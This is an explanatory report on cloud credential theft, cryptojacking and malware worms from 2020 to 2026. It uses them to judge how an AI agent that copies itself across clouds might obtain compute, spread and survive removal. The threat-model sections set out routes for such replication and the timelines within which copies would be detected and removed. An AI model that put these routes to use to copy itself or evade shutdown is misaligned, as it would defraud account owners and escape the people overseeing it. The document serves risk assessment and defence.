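# What cryptojacking and cloud credential abuse reveal about autonomous AI replication

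## What are cloud credential theft, cryptojacking and autonomous AI replication?

Cloud computing means renting computers over the internet from a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, with customers paying for what they use. Cloud credential theft means stealing a key, token or password that lets a person or program act inside a customer's account. Thieves often use these credentials for cryptojacking, which is mining cryptocurrency on someone else's computers without permission. Autonomous replication, a newer idea from research on AI risks, means that an AI agent obtains computing power and starts working copies of itself without human help. Security firms and cloud providers have years of records on cryptojacking that may help in judging how an AI agent that copied itself across clouds would fare.

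### How a cloud account works

A customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, controls rented computers remotely by sending requests to the control plane, the provider's interface for creating, changing and deleting machines, users and permissions. According to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*, when a customer requests a new machine, the control plane finds a physical host with room to spare, connects it to a network, prepares a disk, issues credentials and sets the firewall rules. The running machine belongs to the data plane, so cancelling a stolen key shuts the thief out of the control plane but does not by itself stop machines the thief has already started.

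Every request carries a credential, and each credential has its own permissions. One key may only read files in a single folder, while another may do anything the account's owner can do. *Access Management and Security Groups*, a chapter from an O'Reilly handbook for AWS users, warns that someone with a full-access key can run up thousands of dollars in fees with a few simple requests. A thief who wants to mine needs a credential that can create machines, or one that leads to another credential that can. Microsoft reported in 2023 that in most of the cloud cryptojacking cases it investigated, the first account the intruders took over had more permissions than it should have had. Nearly all of these accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of the password. The investigators saw no trace of mass password guessing, so they suspected that leaked credentials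 were the most common way in.

Cloud providers set quotas that cap how many processors of a given kind a customer can run in a given region, and they review requests to raise them. Intruders without permission to request an increase use up the account's existing quota, often in several regions, according to Microsoft. Some who had permission raised the quota as much as a month before they started any machines.

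Most machines that cloud providers rent out have only ordinary processors (CPUs). Customers can pay more for machines with graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once and suit both mining and running large AI models. According to Microsoft's figures from February 2023, an Nvidia A100, one of the GPUs that thieves abused most, mined about seven times as fast as the cheaper T4.

The provider logs most control-plane actions, and customers can search the log and set alarms on it. Meanwhile, charges build up on the account owner's bill. *A Floating Battleground*, a study by Fuentes, Hilt and colleagues for the security firm Trend Micro, covers mining groups active up to 2021. The researchers ran mining software on their own cloud machine. Processor use rose from 13% to 100%, and the cost of running the machine rose from about $20 a month to $130. The web service on the same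 machine became slow and at times unusable, which the researchers thought would hurt a business more than the bill.

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the provider looks after the infrastructure, while customers manage their own permissions and whatever they install on the machines they rent. Customers are therefore responsible for noticing a thief who has a valid key. In *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, AWS stressed that the intruders behind a late-2025 mining campaign had exploited no flaw in its services and had only used real credentials in ways their owners never intended. The control plane treats a thief's request as being as valid as the owner's, so the signs of theft are behavioral, such as a login from an unfamiliar network or an order for a type of machine the account has never used.

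### Why miners want other people's accounts

Cryptocurrency miners validate transactions on a currency's network. This takes a great deal of calculation, and the network rewards them with new coins. *STRIKE* (Pappy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a classification of cybercrimes, describes three main places where cryptojackers mine at others' expense: in the browsers of people who visit a rigged website, on computers infected with malicious software, and in cloud accounts. MITRE's *Resource Hijacking* (2024), an entry in a widely used catalog of attackers' methods, has a broader category called compute hijacking. It covers any use of a hijacked system's computing power for demanding tasks, with mining as one common purpose. An AI agent running on hijacked machines would fit that definition.

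Stolen cloud accounts appeal to miners because the victim pays the rent. Suppose a machine earns *r* dollars an hour by mining and costs *p* dollars an hour to rent. Someone who pays to rent *n* machines for *T* hours makes *n*(*r* − *p*)*T*. Microsoft judges that mining on cloud machines is unprofitable for anyone who pays the rent, so *r* is smaller than *p*. A thief leaves the rent to the victim and keeps *nrT*, which is positive however small *r* is and grows with every extra machine and hour. The victim loses *npT*, which is more than the thief gains. In attacks that Microsoft observed, the victims' fees exceeded $300,000.

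A cryptojacker wants many machines at once, and a cloud account can supply them. In one case, Microsoft saw an intruder deploy GPU machines in one region after another in three hours. Microsoft also notes that providers may catch people who abuse free trials but find it harder to spot abuse in an established customer's compromised account, where new machines can look like normal use.

The computing resources a thief can use depend on how they broke in. Fuentes and colleagues found groups that mostly broke into individual machines through outdated software or weak passwords. Those machines rarely had GPUs, so the groups mined Monero, which ordinary processors can mine reasonably well, and made up for the low yield by using many machines. A thief with a credential for the control plane can instead order hardware that suits the job, up to the quota. This kind of break-in is more relevant to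 an AI agent that needs GPUs.

Sources differ on how long a miner has to last. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Report Details Different Forms of Cryptominers*, from about 2018, quotes Microsoft researchers who called persistence "a key element", because a miner earns only while it runs. Persistence here means anything that lets an intruder keep or regain access after a first removal. Fuentes and colleagues point out that a miner can turn a profit within a few hours, even if the intruder makes no effort to stay. Both views fit the formula, because a miner earns more the longer it runs but needs no minimum time to be worth the thief's effort.

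MITRE states in its catalog entry on compute hijacking that preventive controls cannot easily stop the technique, because it abuses ordinary features of a system. Owners can still protect their keys, but once a thief has a working key, the damage depends largely on how soon somebody notices and acts.

### What it means for an AI agent to copy itself

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that lets it act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual design. The program, which engineers call scaffolding, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes out its next action. The program carries out that action, for example on a rented machine, then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step. The model usually runs on the computers of a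 company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the program reaches it over the internet.

"Copying itself" could therefore mean two quite different things. In the light version, the agent copies only its program and instructions to another machine, and the new copy calls the same hosted model as the old one. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay from March 2026, puts the files that define an agent built on OpenClaw, a popular framework for such agents, at around 50 kilobytes. In the heavy version, the agent also copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes, nearly three million times the size of those files, and running it takes powerful GPUs.

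A light copy can run on a cheap machine, but it stops working if the company that hosts the model cuts off its access. It also needs an account with that company, bought or stolen (security researchers call the theft of such access LLMjacking). A heavy copy runs the model itself, so no AI company can switch it off remotely, but it needs expensive hardware and a place to get the weights. Getting the weights is not a problem with an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run them.

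Kinniment and colleagues, at the testing organization METR (then ARC Evals), gave the field its term for the danger: "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. They count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- earn an income, whether from freelance jobs or from cybercrime;
- turn that income, or anything else it has, into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
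- recognize when a plan is failing and switch to another.

The researchers deliberately left an agent's theft of its own weights off the list, because they wanted a threshold that would still be meaningful if the weights had already leaked. They worried that it would be very hard to put bounds on what a system past the threshold could do, since it might run for years as thousands or millions of copies. At that scale, even crude crimes such as blackmail could do great damage. The narrower term "autonomous replication", without "adaptation", requires only that the agent get computing power and launch working copies of itself without human help.

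Others have defined ARA differently. According to *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which dates the idea to July 2023, Anthropic put more weight on offensive skills and included whether a model can survive on its own "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". That condition leaves out what happens when people do intervene, which is what the history of cryptojacking is about.

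### Where the two overlap

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues), a set of 86 test tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute, splits replication into four parts, some of which cryptojackers also need.

| Part of replication | What an AI agent would have to do | Do cryptojackers need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get money, accounts and computing power | Yes. A stolen account provides the machines and somebody to pay for them |
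| Exfiltrating weights | Copy the model's files out of the systems that hold them. Light copies and open-weight models can skip this | No. Mining software is small and publicly available |
| Replicating onto compute | Install and start a working copy on a new machine | Yes, though the criminal's scripts can do it from outside. Only a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human input, does it unaided |
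| Persisting on that compute | Keep the copy running for a long time | It helps, but a few hours can be enough |

The first row doesn't show that a stolen credential can bypass identity checks. Black and colleagues' tasks include the checks that providers run on new customers, but a thief who takes over an existing account gets one that has already passed them. An AI agent with a stolen credential would too.

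Cryptojacking miners and self-copying agents are comparable because both need computing power that belongs to someone else, and both last only until someone removes them. An agent could instead earn money and rent its machines honestly, as Kinniment and colleagues allow. Then there would be no victim to notice a strange bill, and we could learn less about the agent from the history of stolen accounts. But it would still be running on a provider's hardware, and the provider could turn it off.

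The comparison may fail where goals, size or adaptability differ. A cryptojacker wants money and keeps what a miner earned before its removal, whereas an agent trying to keep itself running would have nothing left if every copy were removed. Size makes replication harder for the agent, at least when it has to copy a full model. "Replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network," an expert named Watkins said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Adaptability may help the agent. Fuentes and colleagues found that mining groups seldom changed their tools because cloud machines had so little protection, whereas the ability to change a failing plan is part of the definition of ARA. If agents are good at adapting, removal times from the cryptojacking record could underestimate how long they would last.

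### From exposure to eradication

Accounts of these incidents measure time in confusingly different ways, so it helps to use one timeline. Most of its terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the institute's current guidance, describes how organizations detect, contain, eradicate and recover from an incident. According to the guidance, responders usually finished within a day or two when the previous edition came out in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

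Take an invented case, in which a programmer at a small company accidentally publishes a cloud key along with some code.

| Moment | What happens | When |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The key appears on a public website | Monday, 09:00 |
| First use | A stranger logs in with it and creates a spare user account | Monday, 09:40 |
| Start of the copies | Twenty new machines begin mining | Monday, 10:00 |
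| Detection | An engineer reads an alert about unusual spending | Monday, 16:00 |
| Containment | The engineer cancels the key and blocks all new machines | Monday, 16:30 |
| Removal of the copies | The engineer deletes the last of the twenty machines | Monday, 17:30 |
| Eradication | The engineer finds and deletes the spare user account | Thursday, 12:00 |

The time to use, from exposure to first misuse, is 40 minutes. The dwell time, from the intruder's entry to detection, is 6 hours and 20 minutes. The survival time, from the start of a malicious copy to its removal, is the sum of the detection time (6 hours) and the response time (1 hour and 30 minutes), or 7 hours and 30 minutes. Dwell time and survival time can differ greatly, as with the intruders who raised a quota a month before they started any machines.

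Containment means stopping further spread, even if some copies remain. Eradication means removing every copy and every way the intruder could return. Between Monday evening and Thursday noon, the company in the example had no miners and no new machines, but the intruder still had an account there. If the engineer had lifted the block on Tuesday, the mining could have restarted within minutes.

The same timeline would be longer if an AI agent were running instead of the miners. Its copies might start hours apart, each with its own survival time, and some might run in other customers' accounts or with other providers, where this engineer's block has no effect. Eradication would then have to cover those accounts too, along with any stored files and credentials that someone, or the agent itself, could use to start a new copy.

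## How has malware spread through stolen cloud credentials?

Since 2020, security researchers have found several worms that steal cloud credentials from the machines they infect. Most of these worms spread through other routes, such as unprotected software or stolen logins to code-sharing sites, and the criminals took the cloud credentials to use or sell later. In the cases below, researchers describe only one worm, from May 2026, that used a victim's cloud access to copy itself.

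The difference affects what would stop the spread. If all the cloud keys a worm had collected stopped working, a worm that enters through unprotected software would keep spreading and its owners would just have less to sell, but one that needs the keys would be stuck on the machines it already had. An AI agent that spread with stolen cloud credentials would be stuck too, so the few cases where intruders used the stolen keys are the most informative.

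### Early mining worms and the keys they took

Cado Security's *Team TNT*, a report from August 2020, describes a cryptojacking worm whose makers called themselves TeamTNT. It entered machines through Docker, a tool that runs programs in containers, which package a program with everything it needs. Docker can accept commands over a network, and some owners leave it open to the internet without a password. The worm scanned for such machines, used Docker to start a new container, installed itself there and began to mine Monero, all without needing a stolen credential.

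The worm also looked for stored AWS keys on each machine and sent them to TeamTNT's server. Cado's researchers had not seen a worm with functions specific to AWS before. To find out what happened to the keys, they sent the server decoy keys that would alert them if used. Nobody had used the decoys by the time they published, so they concluded that TeamTNT either checked and used the keys by hand or had an automated system that wasn't working.

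This campaign was small. A mining pool, where miners combine their computing power and share the rewards, listed 119 infected systems. The two Monero wallets that Cado found had received about $300, though TeamTNT was also running other campaigns.

TeamTNT's worm was already on a machine, and usually already mining, when it took the keys. Threatpost's *AWS Cryptojacking Worm Spreads Through the Cloud* describes a different order, in which the malware harvests logins, then logs in and installs the miner. That would make the worm an early case of spreading by credentials, but Cado's test with the decoys does not support this account.

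TeamTNT's members also worked by hand. By November 2020, according to Bisson (2020), they were installing Weave Scope, a legitimate tool for managing containers, which let them run commands on a victim's machine without more malware. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) dates TeamTNT's activity from 2019 to 2024.

Mining groups copied each other's code. TeamTNT's worm contained code from Kinsing, another mining worm, that shut down Alibaba Cloud's security tools. Cado Security expected other groups to copy the theft of AWS keys in the same way. Kinsing and WatchDog, a third mining operation, also relied mainly on exposed or unpatched services to get into machines. Fuentes and colleagues found this pattern among mining groups up to 2021.

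The first detailed case of an intruder using stolen keys to get further into a victim's cloud account came in February 2023, and it involved no worm. *SCARLETEEL* (Pellitteri, 2023) describes an attack researchers at the security firm Sysdig found at one of its customers. The intruder broke into a public-facing service running in a container on AWS. The container belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines on which the Kubernetes software runs and manages containers. According to the cloud security firm Wiz, the intruder started a miner there, then obtained the credentials that the cluster used in the customer's AWS account. The intruder used these credentials to list what the account held, copy stored files and take the source code of some of the customer's programs.

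The intruder also found a file that recorded how the customer had set up its cloud systems, and tried to use it to get into other AWS accounts in the same organization. Sysdig judged that the main aim was to steal proprietary software, with mining a lesser concern. Stolen credentials gave the intruder access to more systems, but a person or small team who knew AWS well chose each step. Later that year, Brucato (2023) reported in *SCARLETEEL 2.0* that the operation had returned with tools adapted to get past newer security measures.

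### Worms in the package registries

Programmers usually rely on packages of other people's code, many written by strangers, which they download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package's maintainer uses a login or token to publish new versions, which other people's computers often install automatically. A thief with that login or token can therefore put code on many machines at once.

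The worm that researchers named Shai-Hulud exploited this in September 2025. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025), the security company Socket disclosed it on September 15. Trend Micro traced the break-in to a phishing campaign that tricked a package maintainer into giving up an npm account. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, sets out what happened next:

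1. The malware searched the infected computer for credentials, including GitHub tokens and keys for AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. (GitHub is a site where programmers store and share code.)
2. It sent what it found to the attacker and also posted it in a public folder on GitHub.
3. It logged in to npm as the developer, added its own code to the developer's other packages and published them.

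Anyone who installed one of those packages started the cycle again. Shai-Hulud therefore spread through stolen npm credentials, and it did not use the cloud keys to copy itself.

Counts of the packages affected by the Shai-Hulud worm vary. *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), an alert from Singapore's cybersecurity agency, CSA, counted more than 180, while a CISA alert from the same day, September 23, counted more than 500. Neither figure measures how many computers ran the worm. Trend Micro, which monitors its customers' machines, had not detected Shai-Hulud on any of them when it wrote its early report.

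GitHub, which owns npm, declared the incident resolved on October 23, 2025, but a second wave came in November. BeyondMachines lists the affected packages, which include some from Zapier, PostHog and Postman, whose software many companies build into their own, along with hundreds of supporting packages.

### TeamPCP and the worms of 2026

A group calling itself TeamPCP began much as TeamTNT did. According to The Hacker News (2026), the security firm Beelzebub first documented the group's campaign in December 2025, under the name Operation PCPcat. The group's worm scanned large blocks of internet addresses for open Docker services and for Ray, a system that spreads computing jobs over many machines. It also exploited a newly disclosed flaw in web software. Each infected server then scanned for more victims.

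Morag identified 185 servers that the group had taken over through Docker. Azure hosted 61% of the compromised servers and AWS hosted 36%. The worm collected passwords, cloud keys and SSH keys, which allow remote logins to individual machines. As with TeamTNT, it didn't need these credentials to reach a new victim. Inside a Kubernetes cluster, however, it used the cluster's management interface to install itself in every container it could reach. Activity peaked around Christmas, and then most of the group's servers went quiet. Morag thought the techniques were mostly old and that TeamPCP stood out for the scale on which it automated them.

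TeamPCP then began attacking tools that programmers use. In February 2026 it compromised Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. According to SentinelLABS's *PCPJack*, this led to further attacks, including one on LiteLLM, a library that passes requests to AI models from many companies.

PCPJack is a rival worm that SentinelLABS found on April 28, 2026. On each new machine, it first tries to remove TeamPCP's tools and reports to its operator whether it succeeded. The researchers suspected that a former TeamPCP member was responsible but had no evidence. PCPJack looks for open services in address ranges belonging to AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and others, and it breaks into websites through known flaws. It also tries any SSH keys it finds on other machines and copies itself wherever one works. These keys are stolen credentials, but they give access to machines rather than to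 the cloud accounts that pay for them.

Unusually, PCPJack does not mine cryptocurrency. SentinelLABS thinks its owner makes money from the credentials it steals, through fraud, spam, extortion or resale. A second set of tools on the same server also collected keys for OpenAI's and Anthropic's services, which someone could use for LLMjacking.

On May 11, 2026, TeamPCP released a registry worm of its own. The worm hijacked the automated workflows that projects use to build and publish their software, which gave it valid publishing tokens (Walton, 2026, *Mini Shai Hulud*). It also stole AWS keys and other secrets. Within five hours, the group had published more than 400 malicious versions of 172 packages, according to Hackread's *TeamPCP Used Mini Shai-Hulud Worm to Poison Over 400 npm and PyPI*. Victims included the French AI company Mistral. Unlike the worms of 2025, the worm spread through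 both npm and PyPI.

#### A worm that used cloud access to spread

The closest match for an agent spreading through the cloud came eight days later, in three poisoned versions of durabletask, an official Microsoft package for Python programs. CraftedSignal's *TeamPCP Compromises PyPi Package durabletask* (2026) summarizes the findings Wiz published on May 19. The malware stole credentials for AWS, Azure, Google Cloud and Kubernetes, and tried to open the victim's password managers. It then copied itself to up to five more targets through Kubernetes and AWS Systems Manager, which lets customers run commands remotely on machines they rent.

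The worm could spread only as far as the infected machine's permissions allowed. Wiz's *durabletask* advises victims to search AWS's logs for commands that infected machines sent to other machines. The control plane recorded this spread, whereas a worm that enters through an open Docker service bypasses the cloud account.

The limit of five applied to each infected host. If every copy had found five new targets, 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 hosts would have been infected after three rounds. This is a maximum, because copies in the same account would often pick the same targets, and the total could never exceed the number of machines and containers they could reach.

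#### Later worms

Miasma, a variant of Mini Shai-Hulud, followed in June. Constantin (2026) reported in *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* that the worm used credentials from an earlier compromise to plant malware aimed at AI coding agents. GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, the folders where projects keep their code. In a July advisory on TeamPCP, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) warned that criminals were likely to use the credentials the group had stolen long after the original break-ins.

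The best-documented worm of the year is ChainDrop, which hit npm on August 4, 2026. Likhith (2026) reconstructed the attack for the security firm StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm*. The attacker took over one maintainer's GitHub account and published 11 malicious packages through the projects' own release systems, including keyv, which had more than 150 million downloads a week. The releases carried genuine certificates of origin because these certificates only record which workflow built a package, not whether its owner approved the change.

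The worm then took publishing tokens from computers that installed a poisoned package and used them to infect 433 more packages in less than four hours. Like the earlier Shai-Hulud worms, it collected cloud keys but spread using tokens for the package registry. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that a copy of the worm could also post a stolen GitHub token in public, where other copies could search for it and use it.

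More worms of this kind appeared in the fall. Antipov reported one in late September in *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (2026). It hit both the npm and PyPI registries and started when someone ran the infected code, not when they installed it. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) covers another from October. That month, Trent argued in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (2026) that the pattern had gone "from novel to ordinary" within the year.

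### The main cases side by side

| Campaign | Way in | What it stole | How it spread | Known reach | Found by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeamTNT, August 2020 | Docker services open to the internet | AWS keys and local logins | Automatically, through more open services | 119 systems, providers unknown | Cado Security | The group stayed active for years |
| SCARLETEEL, February 2023 | A vulnerable service in a container | AWS credentials, files and software | By hand, with AWS credentials | One AWS customer, plus an attempt on linked accounts | Sysdig | It returned the same year with new tools |
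| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | A phished package maintainer | npm, GitHub and cloud credentials | Automatically, with npm credentials | More than 500 packages | Socket | A second wave came in November |
| PCPcat (TeamPCP), December 2025 | Open services and a web flaw | Cloud keys, SSH keys and data | Automatically, through more open services | 185 servers found through Docker, mostly on Azure and AWS | Beelzebub | The group moved on to programmers' tools |
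| PCPJack, April 2026 | Open services and known web flaws | Cloud, email and financial credentials | Automatically, by the same routes and with SSH keys | Searched at least three clouds, number of victims unknown | SentinelLABS | It was still circulating at the time of the report |
| Mini Shai-Hulud (TeamPCP), May 2026 | Hijacked build systems | AWS, GitHub and Kubernetes credentials | Automatically, with publishing tokens | 172 packages in two registries | Several firms, including Socket and StepSecurity | The Miasma variant followed in June |
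| durabletask (TeamPCP), May 2026 | A poisoned Microsoft package | Credentials for three clouds, and passwords | Automatically, with AWS and Kubernetes access | Up to five targets per infected host | Wiz | Wiz published a warning and a list of checks |
| ChainDrop, August 2026 | A hijacked GitHub account | npm, GitHub and cloud credentials | Automatically, with publishing tokens | 444 packages | StepSecurity, among others | npm began removing packages the same day |

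### How common each kind is

All eight campaigns collected cloud credentials, and seven involved malware that copied itself. Three of these worms (TeamTNT's, PCPcat and PCPJack) spread mainly through exposed services. Another three (Shai-Hulud, Mini Shai-Hulud and ChainDrop) used credentials for publishing software to spread. Only the durabletask worm used access to the victim's cloud account to spread.

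These are famous cases, not a random sample, and researchers are more likely to write up a worm that does something new. More than three in seven of all attacks on cloud machines probably come in through exposed services. Morag notes that criminals are scanning and compromising thousands of such services at any given time.

The groups overlap somewhat. PCPcat spread between organizations through open services, but inside a Kubernetes cluster it moved using access it found there. PCPJack did something similar with SSH keys. Both worms used stolen access mostly to go deeper into organizations they had already entered. The durabletask worm also used AWS access this way, and relied on the poisoned package to reach new organizations.

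Worms favor publishing tokens, probably in part because the tokens let them spread further. A cloud key opens one customer's account, or a few linked ones, while a token for a popular package lets a worm reach everyone who installs it. Open services have a similar advantage, since anyone can scan the whole internet for them. An AI agent trying to spread widely would face the same choice, and might well use cloud keys only for computing power.

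The seven worms spread to machines their victims already had. None of the reports describes a worm using a stolen key to order new machines, as cryptojackers do, and then spreading to them. Existing machines were enough because each worm was a small program that could run almost anywhere. An agent that carried its own large model would probably have to order new machines as cryptojackers do and then copy itself onto them as worms do.

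### How often one campaign ran on several clouds

Malware now routinely steals credentials for several clouds. Shai-Hulud and the durabletask worm both looked for credentials to AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, and IC3 reports that CanisterWorm, another of TeamPCP's programs, did the same. There is much less evidence of copies running on several clouds. Of the eight campaigns, only PCPcat has a breakdown by provider. PCPJack searched the addresses of at least three clouds, but SentinelLABS doesn't say how many machines it infected in each.

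The cloud provider makes little difference to how the registry worms spread, because a poisoned package runs on any computer that installs it, whether a laptop or a rented server. Unit 42 saw infected machines on four continents contact a new ChainDrop server within about 19 hours of its going live, but didn't group them by cloud provider. ChainDrop probably ran on several providers' machines, given how many companies use the packages.

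PCPcat shows that a worm can spread between cloud providers without an account with either, because an exposed Docker service works the same way on Azure as on AWS. No comparable case exists of a worm stealing a key for one cloud from a machine in another and using it to copy itself across. The SCARLETEEL intruder tried something similar by hand, but only between AWS accounts within one organization. The public record therefore contains only partial precedents for an AI agent that spreads between clouds using stolen credentials.

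### What reports mean by "worm"

TeamTNT's program, PCPcat and PCPJack were all worms in the strict sense, because each looked for new machines, broke in and installed a copy of itself without human action.

The registry worms are a less clear case of spreading without human help. They copy themselves into packages on their own, but each copy then sits in the registry until a computer installs it. Often a build server does this on a schedule, with nobody involved. In other cases, a programmer has to install the package, unaware of what is in it. The September 2026 worm also needed somebody to run the code after it was installed.

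This makes the reported figures hard to compare. TeamTNT's 119 and PCPcat's 185 are computers, while ChainDrop's 444 are packages, 11 of which the attacker had poisoned without using the worm. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted package versions and reported more than 1,300, whereas Likhith had found 2,212. Counts of packages or versions don't measure how many copies were running. Unit 42 detected ChainDrop running in 10 separate environments, though it could see only a small part of the world's computers. Anyone estimating how many copies of an AI agent were at large would need the number running.

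Most of these programs copied themselves without instructions but were still controlled by an operator, although the word "worm" can also suggest that nobody is in charge. PCPJack's copies check a Telegram channel for commands, and the operator can tell them which part of the internet to search next. ChainDrop's copies looked up their server's address in a record on the Ethereum blockchain. On the evening of the attack, the operator changed that record with a single transaction, which redirected every copy still running. The server could also send new code for the copies to run, although it sent none when Unit 42 tested it.

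## How soon is a stolen credential used, and how soon is the abuse noticed?

Thieves can misuse a cloud key within minutes of its exposure and have miners running within ten minutes of logging in. How long the mining then goes unnoticed is much less certain. The best-known figure, a median of 14 days, covers targeted intrusions of every kind, and nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for cryptojacking.

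### Keys leaked on GitHub

Programmers often publish keys by accident along with their code. *How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019) measured how often this happens on GitHub. The researchers searched files newly published from October 2017 to April 2018 and a snapshot of 13% of the site's open-source projects. They looked for keys with formats distinctive enough for a program to recognize, which included cryptographic keys and keys to 11 major platforms, such as AWS and Google Cloud. More than 100,000 projects contained such keys, thousands of new keys appeared every day, and most stayed online for weeks or longer. The researchers consider these figures a minimum because they skipped passwords and any key without a recognizable format.

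A thief could have run the same searches, which needed only one ordinary account and stayed within GitHub's limits. By repeating them every half hour, the researchers found 99% of the new files that matched. At that pace, a search finds a new key an average of 15 minutes after it is posted. Deleting the key afterwards doesn't help much, because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project's files.

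Meli and colleagues studied other people's leaks, which show how soon a thief could find a key. Other researchers have planted keys to learn how soon thieves actually find them. The most detailed test is Unit 42's *CloudKeys in the Air*, from 2023. Unit 42 set up AWS accounts with broad permissions and published the keys in copies of randomly chosen GitHub projects. It then deleted the keys from the current version of each project but left them in the history, so that the leak would look less like a trap.

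An intruder used the keys within five minutes, in a campaign Unit 42 named EleKtra-Leak. GitHub had already spotted the keys and told AWS, which automatically restricted them within two minutes. In the example Unit 42 published, AWS imposed the restrictions at 13:30:22 and the intruder's first request came at 13:34:15. The researchers had to lift the restrictions to see what the intruder would do next. The intruder's automated scripts sent more than 400 requests across several AWS regions in seven minutes and started large machines to mine Monero.

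Unit 42 also writes that the intruder could launch "a full-scale mining operation" within five minutes of exposure. From the logs, five minutes seems to have been the time to the first request, since the requests alone took another seven minutes.

The campaign was making money despite AWS's restrictions. Between August 30 and October 6, 2023, Unit 42 counted 474 of the intruder's miners, each probably a separate AWS machine, but could not tell how long each had been mining. The researchers suspect the keys used to start these machines had leaked somewhere other than GitHub, or in a form AWS didn't detect.

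Planted keys are an imperfect test of how soon thieves use stolen credentials, because thieves learn to recognize them. The EleKtra-Leak intruder appeared to keep a list of AWS accounts that repeatedly leaked keys, and to avoid them. Unit 42 therefore created new accounts for each attempt. Without that precaution, researchers could find no misuse and wrongly conclude that thieves are slow. The form of the key matters too. When Unit 42 first planted keys in a simple encoding instead of plain text, nobody used them.

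Some tests found even shorter times. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* describes a test in which researchers published AWS keys on GitHub and saw the first abuse in under a minute. Journal of Cyber Policy's *Clutch Security Uncovers How Attackers Exploit Secrets in Seconds* carries the announcement of a wider test by the security company Clutch, which leaked credentials through cloud services, build systems, programmers' forums and other places. Attackers exploited some of them in less than a minute.

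Clutch argues that such speeds undermine the common practice of replacing keys every 30, 90 or 120 days. This seems right for keys that leak in public. A key that leaks at a random point in a 30-day cycle stays valid for another 15 days on average, while a thief may need only a minute to use it.

However, the first person to try a planted key may not be a thief. A writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, posted AWS keys to GitHub and was alerted within minutes that somebody was testing them. Almost all the attempts came from a single company. In another test, the keys went untried for days. Unit 42's result is stronger evidence of theft than an alert alone, because the researchers watched the intruder go on to mine cryptocurrency.

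### From the first login to a running miner

AWS's account of the late-2025 mining campaign measures time from a later point, the intruders' first login with a stolen credential. Miners were running within ten minutes of that login. AWS first detected the activity on November 2, according to The Hacker News (2025), which saw the company's findings before their publication in December.

The intruders spent part of that time finding out what each account could do. They looked up its quotas and tested their permissions without starting anything, which AWS suggests customers could watch for as an early warning. Then they ordered as much computing power as they could. In some accounts they created more than 50 clusters of containers. They also set up 14 groups of machines, each with a target of 20 machines and a ceiling of 999. Together the groups would have held 280 machines at their targets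 and 13,986 at their ceilings, though quotas would normally stop them long before the ceilings. They set some of the groups to use GPU machines of the kind companies rent for AI work. The intruders used up whatever quota was left by starting more machines directly.

AWS didn't publish how the credentials leaked, how many customers were affected or how long the miners ran. The intruders' container image, the software package used to start each container, had more than 100,000 downloads, but this is a poor guide to the number of victims because one account can download the image many times. For example, an account with 50 clusters that each downloaded it ten times would produce 500 downloads, so 200 such accounts would produce 100,000.

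*The Sub-10-Minute Cloud Takeover*, by the security company Qualys, compares this campaign with an intrusion in which the attacker had help from AI. That attacker found an AWS key in a publicly readable storage folder. In less than eight minutes, the attacker had moved through 19 user accounts and roles and was running hosted AI models at the victim's expense. Qualys argues that AI shortens the time attackers spend working out what to do in an unfamiliar account. That may well be true, but the miners were nearly as fast with ordinary scripts. Most of the speed in both cases probably comes from the cloud's control plane, which carries out any valid request automatically.

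Criminals have also become faster at passing stolen access to one another. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual study by Google's incident-response business, found that when one group breaks in and another takes over, the median time between the break-in and the second group's arrival fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. According to Mandiant, this is because the first group now often works directly with the second and installs the second group's tools during the break-in, instead of selling the access later.

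### Leaked keys that keep working

A leaked key that nobody misuses in the first few minutes can remain dangerous for years. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for leaked secrets, later retests those it has confirmed to be valid. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that nearly 70% of the secrets confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and just over 64% still worked a year later. Owners therefore cancelled only about one in twelve of the remaining secrets during 2025.

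Leaked secrets from later years are more likely to still work. Of those GitGuardian found in 2025, 77% worked when it retested them. Comparing the years suggests that owners who don't cancel a leaked secret early rarely cancel it later. GitGuardian blames companies' fear of breaking their own programs, which may depend on the old key. These figures cover secrets for many kinds of service and may overstate the problem for AWS keys on GitHub, which AWS restricts automatically.

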